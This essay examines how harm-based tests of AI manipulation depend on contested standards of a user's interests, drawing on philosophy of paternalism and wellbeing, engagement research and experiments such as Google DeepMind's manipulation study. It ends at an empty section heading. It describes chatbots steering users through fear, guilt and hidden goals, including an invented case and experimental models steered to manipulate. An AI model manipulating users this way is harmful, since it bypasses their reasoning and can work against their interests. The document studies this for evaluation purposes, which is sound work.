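# Who defines a user's interests: paternalism in welfare-based tests of AI manipulation

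## How a harm-based test of manipulation works and what it leaves open

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation need a way to tell it apart from ordinary influence. A chatbot that explains a mortgage changes what its user believes, and so does a chatbot that frightens the user into buying insurance. One common approach is a harm-based test, which counts an influence as manipulative, or as manipulation worth worrying about, only if it harms the person influenced. Applying it requires a standard of interests, which is a rule for deciding whether the person ended up better or worse off. The choice of that rule opens the test to a charge of paternalism, which here means putting somebody else's idea of a good life in place of the user's own.

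In an invented case, Dana tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her partner of four years and take a job abroad. The chatbot dwells on how lonely the first winter would be, suggests that her doubts come from tiredness, and keeps returning to the kind things she has said about her partner. She stays, and a year later she is calm, sleeps well and seldom thinks about the job. Without the conversation she would have gone, had a miserable winter, and built a life she found harder and more interesting. Two of her friends agree on all of this, including how her life abroad would have gone, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement about whether the chatbot harmed her. One thinks it helped her, because she is happier and more secure than she would have been. The other thinks it deprived her of what she most wanted.

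### The steps of the test

A harm-based test takes a case like Dana's through four steps:

1. Identify the influence: what the AI system did, and which belief or choice changed because of it.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning the situation without the influence.
3. Work out how the person fares with the influence and how she would have fared at the baseline.
4. Apply a standard of interests to decide which of the two is better for her.

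*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier definitions of manipulation along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives concern whether training rewards the system for changing people, as when a recommender does better with users whose tastes are easy to predict. Intent concerns whether the system acts as if it were planning to change people, and covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A harm-based test makes harm decisive, with or without the other three.

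Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it causes harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this is far too broad. It would include a tutoring system that picks the order of maths exercises, even though the system is useful because it changes what students believe. It would also include influence that a person has knowingly asked for.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill defines manipulation partly in terms of the person's interests. In her 2014 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), manipulation is direct influence on someone's beliefs, desires or emotions that makes her fall short of the ideals for such states, "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or in ways that are probably against her self-interest in the situation at hand. An influence that happens to do the person good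 can therefore still meet the definition, provided that influence of that kind usually doesn't. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper by the philosopher Michael Klenk, gives a stricter summary of her view, on which manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest. Under the strict version, Dana's friends disagree about whether any manipulation took place. Under Barnhill's own wording, they have to consider what usually happens to people whom a chatbot scares out of leaving, which raises the same dispute about what is good for such people.

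Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation includes a case close to Dana's. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and her acquaintance Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving's act is plausibly justified on balance, but it still seems that an honest way of helping her would have been better, and the benefit to Tonya does not remove that objection. The objection is usually described as process harm, which is the wrong done by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the loss a person suffers because the influence changed what she believes or does. A harm-based test tests for outcome harm. Judging the process alone is a rival approach that has its own problems.

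### Better off than what?

Carroll and colleagues take their account of harm from *Counterfactual harm* (2022) by Richens, Beard and Thompson. On this account an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the action not happened. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and it is the most widely accepted definition of harm. What Richens and colleagues added was a formula. In simplified notation, for an action whose outcome is already known:

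harm = expected value of max{0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome)}

U is the person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by her own preferences. Whoever applies the formula chooses the default action, such as giving no treatment, as the point of comparison. The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given everything that did happen. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out the possibilities in which she would have done worse under the default, which a matching formula counts as benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

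Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients to show why it is worth measuring harm and benefit separately. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Likewise, if a chatbot's relationship advice helps some users and harms as many others to the same degree, average wellbeing doesn't change, but the harmed users still have a complaint. Those users are hard to identify because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. The comparison requires a causal model of that person, which outcome statistics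 alone do not provide.

The formula also requires somebody to specify two things. One is the default action, against which harm is measured. For a drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice. For a chatbot the candidates include silence, an even-handed list of considerations and a suggestion to see a counsellor. If Dana's sister would have talked her out of leaving anyway, the conversation did Dana no harm compared with having no chatbot, but it may have done her a great deal of harm compared with a chatbot that helped her think the decision through.

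Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty in recommender systems. If a person's initial state is the baseline, every significant change counts as harm, though people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Other researchers estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without a recommender. But "no recommender" could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no platform, and the natural shift might itself move people to the left, to the right or towards the extremes. Choosing that shift as the neutral baseline is therefore a value judgement as well as a modelling choice.

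The test also leaves U, the utility of each outcome, unspecified. U is easy to set in the medical example (1 if the patient lives, 0 if the patient dies), but in Dana's case the whole dispute is over how to set it. Rival definitions of harm also depend on utilities that somebody has to assign. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), for example, still needs them, although it gives a central role to a default level of utility and finds harm in some cases where the counterfactual account finds none. Carroll and colleagues warn that sorting influence into harmful, neutral and beneficial is value-laden, and that in realistic settings it will be "politically fraught".

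### The standard of interests in Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure both kinds of harm. The team, from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In their framework manipulation always involves process harm. Outcome harm requires more: the manipulation must succeed, and the resulting change must be detrimental to the person's self-interest, a condition for which they cite Barnhill. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.)

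Each participant first rated their position from 0 to 100 on a policy, the division of an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then talked to a model under explicit steering, in which its instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third got non-explicit steering, in which the model had the hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent facts. The control group read flip cards, which also favored one side. Everyone then gave a final position and faced choices with apparent stakes, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

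The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant who started opposed to the model's goal crossed the midpoint towards it. They counted a belief as strengthened if a participant who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table uses odds ratios to compare the model with the flip cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A value above 1 means the outcome was more likely after talking to the model. A dagger marks results whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

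| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle (petition or advice) | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects in finance are large. Among participants who began on the other side, 65 per cent switched under explicit steering, against 35 per cent of those who read the cards. But the table doesn't measure detriment. The researchers had the model argue for a policy with some participants and against it with others, and for the steady fund with some and the risky fund with others, and they counted shifts in either direction. In the British and American versions, the steady fund might gain about 8 per cent in a good year and lose about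 2 per cent in a bad one, while the risky fund might go up or down by 25 per cent or more. Which fund suits a person depends on how long she can wait and how badly a loss would hurt, and the experiment doesn't determine which fund suited each participant.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they use change in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, because causing real harm to participants would be unethical. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy". It is a sensible way to measure how much a model can change what people believe or do. But it doesn't show how often those changes are against people's interests, which the definition of manipulation requires.

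The choice of baseline also affects the results. In the study, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 59 per cent of eligible participants in health and only 49 per cent in finance. But the odds ratio relative to the cards is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance, because the health cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of their readers and the finance cards only 17 per cent. The researchers suggest that the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. With less convincing health cards, the same model's health results might have looked much more alarming.

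The public policy experiments give little support to using the frequency of manipulative cues to infer outcome harm. Such cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, but participants in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Another language model counted the cues, scoring 95 per cent accuracy on clear examples labelled by experts and 57 per cent on a set of hard cases labelled by other people.

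### Paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says one person acts paternalistically towards another if she meets three conditions: she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, does so without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will improve his welfare or otherwise promote his good. The first condition may not apply to a chatbot that persuades Dana, because it takes no option away from her. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader version that covers interference with a person's decision-making, so it easily applies to conversation.

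The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to stop him from harming other people. The man's own good, Mill wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant." Mill allowed one sort of exception. Suppose a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop the man even when he knows exactly what he is doing. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher associated with soft paternalism, accepted intervention to supply information or point out a flaw in reasoning when a choice is not fully voluntary, so long as the voluntary choice that follows stands. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*,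 likewise judges intervention by whether the person chose in a substantially voluntary way.

Dworkin distinguishes this from a disagreement about means and ends. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that defeat a person's own aims, such as leaving the seatbelt off when one cares more about safety than convenience, while a strong paternalist also corrects the aims. If Dana wrongly believed that her new visa would stop her from ever coming home, a weak or soft paternalist could want the chatbot to correct her mistake. Keeping her at home on the grounds that security matters more than adventure, whatever she thinks, is both strong and hard paternalism.

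A test starts to interfere with people only when a developer trains a model to pass it. If the test's standard ranks calm above adventure, the conversation with Dana passes, and the developer has no reason to stop the chatbot from steering people like her. If it ranks adventure above calm, the developer has a reason to make the model unsettle users who are content where they are.

### What could make Dana better off

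A standard of interests relies, openly or not, on a theory of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful to her or morally admirable in her, and links it to self-interest. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit in dividing these theories into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* explains and then criticises.

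Hedonistic theories define a person's good as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, the friend who approves of Dana's year has a strong case. In the best-known objection, a machine feeds pleasant experiences to a person floating in a tank, and many people deny that she would be living well.

Desire theories hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires over its whole course. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. Dana wanted to go, which favours the second friend. But a year later she wants to stay, so a desire theorist needs a way to weigh her earlier desire against the later one, which the chatbot helped to produce.

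Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The psychologist Martin Seligman, for instance, proposed positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Dana's year at home may well do better on relationships and worse on accomplishment, so two people who accept the same list can disagree about whether the year is good for her if they weight those items differently.

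The choice of theory also determines where process harm ends and outcome harm begins. Dworkin points out that if being respected as an independent agent is part of a person's good, whether she is better off after a paternalistic act is partly a normative question. On that view, Dana lost something as soon as the chatbot started using her fear of loneliness to influence her, however pleasant the following year was. A pure hedonist would see no loss unless the influence caused her pain.

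The objection to harm-based tests is that the facts establish what happened to Dana, and perhaps what would have happened otherwise, but not which life is better for her. Whoever supplies the standard decides that, and can then present the verdict as a finding about Dana's interests when it partly reflects their own values. A researcher who values independence and a company that values contented subscribers could apply the same test to the same transcript and reach opposite results, while both claim to be judging by the user's interests.

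When a chatbot talks a pensioner into wiring his savings to a fraudster, it makes little difference who picked the standard of welfare, because he is worse off whether it is based on pleasure, desire or any plausible list of goods. The charge of paternalism has force when the standards conflict and someone other than the user picks one. An obvious remedy is to let the user set the standard, by inferring her interests from what she chooses and what she says she wants.

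## Choices, ratings and stated wishes as the measure

By the simplest standard, a user is better off when she gets more of what she chooses or says she wants. Economists use "revealed preference" for a preference inferred from what a person does and "stated preference" for one she reports when asked. Dana's two preferences conflict from the start, because she told the chatbot she was leaving and then stayed.

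### What each input records

Companies get data on continued use from every user without having to ask for it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A user who lingered may have been enjoying herself, angry, or still looking for what she came for.

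A thumbs-up records a user's reaction soon after a reply or conversation, and it depends heavily on what she thinks she is rating. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. A company would therefore have reason to prefer the warm versions if it asked users about enjoyment, but not if it asked only about helpfulness.

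In a pairwise comparison, a person picks the better of two replies. Her pick doesn't show how much better that reply was, whether either was good, or why she chose it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. People typically chose it because it seemed to understand them or was easy to talk to, and they chose it for its useful advice no more often than they chose the others for theirs.

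Survey answers can cover things that clicks don't show, such as what a person hopes to be doing in a year. But people misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Willingness to pay measures how strongly people want something, and using real money gives them a reason to answer carefully. However, the amount they will pay also depends on how much money they have and on what they think will happen if they don't pay.

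### The case for trusting the user

Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. No researcher knows what Dana's evenings with her partner are like, or how much the job abroad means to her. A standard built on her choices and wishes uses that knowledge without requiring her to explain it. It also seems to keep other people's values out of the test. If one user wants blunt criticism of her novel and another wants encouragement, a chatbot can serve both well by giving each what she wants, and nobody has to decide whose attitude to writing is better.

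The standard follows almost directly from desire theories of wellbeing. A hedonist can also treat choices as evidence of wellbeing, since people often choose what they enjoy, though this evidence can mislead.

### When the measures disagree

For their main study, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed), and asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users in the audit rated its posts only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), and rated its political posts lower than the chronological feed's political posts (by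 0.18).

The obvious response is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with a third feed, built from the posts each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and posts hostile to the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed could draw on only about twenty posts per user, and a larger pool might have included more posts by opponents who were civil. Still, somebody who thinks citizens are better off hearing from their opponents would object to this feed, even though it follows users' wishes more closely.

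Kirk and colleagues found a similar split within their month of conversations. In the first session the relationship-seeking models had an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, and by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. Over the same weeks people grew sadder about conversations ending, and more steeply so with those models. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, the kind developers typically use in training, overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. (Using the system can also alter the choices that are supposed to judge it: in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards.)

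More data about behaviour can't settle which of these measures to trust. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both what a person prefers and how rational she is from observation alone without making normative assumptions. A man who watches videos until two in the morning may be a competent chooser who loves videos, or a poor chooser who would rather be asleep. The record of what he watched fits both descriptions. Franklin and colleagues also report that recommender systems have largely dropped users' ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason to drop them if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it shows that ratings are a worse measure of users' interests only if we already assume that behaviour is the right measure.

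### A model of impulsive use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can go wrong even if its only goal is to make its users happy. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to infer that the guest wanted more.

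In their model each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considered side, system 2. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average. Each item also takes the place of whatever else the user could be doing, which is worth *W*. Separately, after each item there is a probability *p*, which the authors call "moreishness", that system 1 is hooked, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

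A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The second lasts for as long as system 1 stays hooked, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and during it system 2 pays the cost *W* for nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

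The utility here is system 2's. If it would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

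A platform that measures only session length would see the third row as a big improvement on the first, although the user has lost four fifths of the benefit. If *p* rises to five sixths, sessions reach 10 items and utility falls to zero. The last row also has 10-item sessions but a utility of 10, and the platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone. Any increase in *p* beyond five sixths makes the user quit altogether, so as *p* rises the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

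The model depends on a decision about whose utility to count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and system 1's as an obstacle. Most people would agree about the potato chips, but the answer is less clear for someone who plans her evenings sensibly and enjoys them most when they don't go to plan. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. An analyst who always favors system 2's preferences is taking a view about how to live, even if it is widely shared.

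### TikTok and Instagram in 2023

Users' valuations can also mislead when nobody is being impulsive. In summer 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They later asked what it would be worth to her if all participating students at her university, including her, deactivated their accounts.

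| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

TikTok makes its users better off according to the first question and worse off according to the second. The students' answers are consistent, because quitting alone means missing what everybody else is talking about. Fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. In the researchers' framework, the $79 gap between the two TikTok figures is the cost of being left out. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, where being left out matters less, users valued the product under both questions.

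These figures don't describe students in general, because only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part. The median Instagram user in the final sample still slightly preferred to keep the platform. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up. Participants in the Instagram survey, though, had put the chance of that at about 45 per cent on average.

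The two answers are awkward for a harm-based test because both come from the users, in dollars, about the same app. They differ because the questions use different baselines. A test of an AI study assistant could have the same problem if students pay for it mainly because their classmates have it. Asking what they would pay to keep it would suggest a large benefit, while asking whether they wish it had never been introduced might suggest a loss. The person who writes the question would therefore determine which result the test reports.

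### Preferences about preferences

One fix is to let the user remain the judge of her interests but ask about her meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure. In another example, one of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out.

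Ashton and Franklin respond to proposals to penalise a recommender for moving people's tastes away from where they would otherwise have gone. Such a penalty also blocks changes that people welcome, as when a recommender slowly gets the mushroom-hater to enjoy mushrooms and he is grateful. They argue that a system needs information about what the user wants to become in order to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Ideally the system would ask for the user's consent before showing something likely to change her, much as film classifications warn viewers. Dana's chatbot could have asked whether she wanted help sticking to her decision or reconsidering it.

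Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could now ask its users how many hours they would like to spend on Facebook over the coming month, and adjust its recommendations to fit. If a user says ten hours and the feed keeps her there for thirty, a test could count the extra twenty against the feed without anyone else deciding how much Facebook is good for her. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such a question would also help to expose moreishness, as with the user in the third row of the table, who wanted 5 items and saw 9.

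### Whether to honour the answer

A platform that earns money from attention has a reason not to ask users what they want, or to ask and do little about the answer. TikTok showed teenagers a prompt by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), which drew on internal documents from state investigations, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The company measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reported that Kentucky's lawsuit alleged TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent. TikTok, rather than its users, chose the 60-minute limit, but a company with these incentives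 would have the same reason to neglect a limit that a user set for herself.

An honest company would still have to decide how much weight to give the answer. People often say they want to spend less time online without wanting it very much. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The model of impulsive use supports this. Suppose that moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that *v* is 2 + *p* instead of 2, with *q* still at 0.8. System 2's utility then peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is roughly 0.55, even though the user sees about one item more than she wanted. Removing everything moreish would hold her to the number she wanted but lower her utility to 5. Asking what she would want if she understood all this would replace her actual answer with a corrected one.

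Carroll and colleagues note that respecting certain meta-preferences may be ethically unacceptable. Two invented cases show why the reason for refusing matters. A man asks a chatbot to help him stop feeling sorry for the neighbours he is harassing. Refusing him protects other people, which Mill's principle allows. A woman with anorexia asks for help to stop wanting food. She is sincere, she may have held the wish for years, and it concerns exactly what meta-preferences are supposed to govern. Nearly everyone would want the chatbot to refuse her too, but for her own good. A soft paternalist could say that the illness makes her wish less than fully voluntary. That may well be true, but she would probably reject that judgement about her, and the standard was supposed to avoid such judgements.

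Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also influence users' meta-preferences, and so get permission for changes the users would once have refused. Carroll and colleagues propose also asking users after a change whether they approve of it.

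## The "as judged by themselves" standard

The "as judged by themselves" standard is familiar from the debate about nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any option. In *Nudge* (2008), the book that made the term famous, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein said they wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Applied to AI, the standard counts an influence as good for a user if she would herself judge that it left her better off. It seems well suited to a harm-based test because the researcher needs no theory of wellbeing, and the user can take into account what actually happened, which she could not do when she stated her wishes beforehand.

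### Two readings of the phrase

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" achieves less than it seems to. Thaler and Sunstein had written that better-designed choices could improve people's lives as judged by their own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat", and Thaler later insisted that he and Sunstein "just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors". Sugden took this as an answer to the charge of paternalism, then asked whose judgement the phrase refers to and found two answers in their book.

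On the broad reading, it is the judgement the person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. That could justify nearly any nudge towards health. But take a man, whom Sugden calls Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks he eats sensibly. A flawless version of Bill might eat less fat, but it doesn't follow that the real Bill wants anyone to steer him. Sugden adds that Thaler and Sunstein have no independent way of identifying errors. When they discuss obesity, they don't point to a particular mistake in anybody's reasoning. They start from the harm obesity does and infer that obese people must be choosing badly. Sugden calls that argument "straightforwardly paternalistic", whatever its merits. (He also has a more general case against such "purified" preferences, which threatens any standard based on what an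 ideal version of the user would want.)

On the narrow reading, the standard refers to the judgement of the actual person, who knows she is giving in to temptation. Thaler once saw his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts and moved the bowl to the kitchen. The guests could have gone there for more, but they thanked him. Their thanks showed that they wanted the nudge, as Sugden agrees, so there is no need to imagine what wiser guests would have wanted.

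Sugden doubts that many cases are like this. Suppose Jane, who is overweight, knows what dieticians advise and usually picks the cake in the cafeteria. Asked why on a questionnaire, she might say that she always resolves to skip the cake and then can't resist it. Or she might say that she has no wish to live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts will probably change their advice. A psychologist could find a bias behind any of these answers. But Jane admits a failure only in the answer about temptation, so only that answer gives grounds for saying that she wants a nudge. Sugden guesses that most people would give one of the others. If he is right, Thaler and Sunstein need the broad reading to justify most of their health nudges, and the narrow one to claim that people want them.

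### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, denied that the phrase was ever meant to rebut the charge of paternalism. He and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism about means, like that of a GPS device that knows better than the driver how to reach the place she has chosen. The purpose of the phrase, he wrote, is to limit what paternalists may do. He then divided the cases into three classes:

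- **Clear prior preferences.** Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine, but he sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted to do.
- **Self-control problems.** Ted wishes he had never started smoking and can't stop. Graphic pictures on the packet finally get him to quit, and he is glad.
- **Preferences created by the nudge.** Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which is cheap but covers less and makes her pay more before the insurance starts. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world her default is the more expensive and more generous Gold plan, and there she prefers Gold.

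Mary will approve of either plan, so the person setting the default can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that in such cases there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into what is good for her. Alternatively, he says, one could find out what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He still considers the standard useful because it rules out any nudge whose results people dislike once they have them.

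He also disputed Sugden's guess about self-control. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control issue, large or small.

### Sugden's rejoinder

Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, accepted cases like Luke's but objected mainly to Sunstein's assumption that people settle into a stable verdict after a nudge. In another of Sunstein's examples, a doctor stresses how much Thomas could lose by refusing an operation, and Thomas agrees to it and is content. Sugden asks us to suppose that, shortly before surgery, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. Thomas has then made two opposite judgements, both his own, and the standard offers no way to choose between them.

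Sugden replied that the survey set a very low bar for having a self-control problem. It also began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He proposed counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves, and mentioned a British betting firm whose 2.7 million online users were locking about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button". That is one account in 900 each week, but it would add up to nearly 6 per cent of users over a year if nobody pressed the button twice, so the figure doesn't show that self-control problems are rare.

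Sunstein's defence works when a person has a stable aim. A chatbot that reminds Luke to take his pills passes the test and one that talks him out of taking them fails, and neither result depends on anyone else's view of health. When the influence itself causes the person to approve of it, Sugden's objection stands, and Sunstein largely concedes it. They still disagree about what to do in those cases. Sunstein would look for evidence about welfare, but Sugden suspects that this means reconstructing what Mary would prefer if she made no errors, and he doubts that such a preference exists.

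Dana's case is hard because the conversation reversed her preference. Sunstein describes a similar case, in which a man liked making phone calls while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind. Sunstein leaves open whether to consult the man's earlier or later preferences.

### Asking for a verdict

Researchers can apply the standard by measuring post-interaction endorsement, which is a user's approval of an AI influence after it has happened. The simplest way is to ask users, "Did this conversation leave you better or worse off?" A separate question should cover the method, since Dana could be glad she stayed and still resent how the chatbot kept her there.

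Few AI experiments from 2025 and 2026 include either question directly, though several include a similar one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) asked participants whether a decision had rested on their own judgement rather than on the AI agent's influence, which they could answer reliably only if they had noticed the influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned of a chatbot's hidden goal and rated whether it was morally wrong. They were judging the goal, and a person can condemn a goal that did her no harm. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used an established five-item scale of decision regret, but its participants imagined themselves as an employee in a story.

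*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked about regret after real conversations. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had access to their answers to a long survey, another had access to the previous days' conversations, and a control version had no personal information. At the end, participants with the personalised versions reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided than the control group did. But every group talked to an AI, so the comparison can't show how much regret the advice caused. Five days is also very little time for a decision about a relationship to turn out badly.

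### Before the conversation and right after it

A user who is asked before the conversation gives a judgement that the AI has not yet influenced. She knows what she wants, but she has to guess what the chatbot will say, and she may reject a change that she would welcome after hearing the reasons for it. The question can also change the conversation that follows. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a study of 1,500 participants, some of whom were told in advance that the chatbot meant to persuade them. In that group, 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1 per cent of the control group. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about a range of possible influences some days earlier, without saying which one to expect.

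Right after the conversation, the user remembers what the chatbot said, but she has not yet lived with the consequences and often doesn't know the chatbot's goal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had people ask for advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The 250 participants in the control group moved an average of 15 points towards the model's goal on a 100-point belief scale. They then rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.0 out of 7.

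Early enthusiasm can also fade for reasons unrelated to deception. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were more willing than a control group to recommend the experience, by 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. As the title indicates, the chatbot helped people make progress, so a drop in approval doesn't necessarily mean the benefit has gone.

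### After a debriefing

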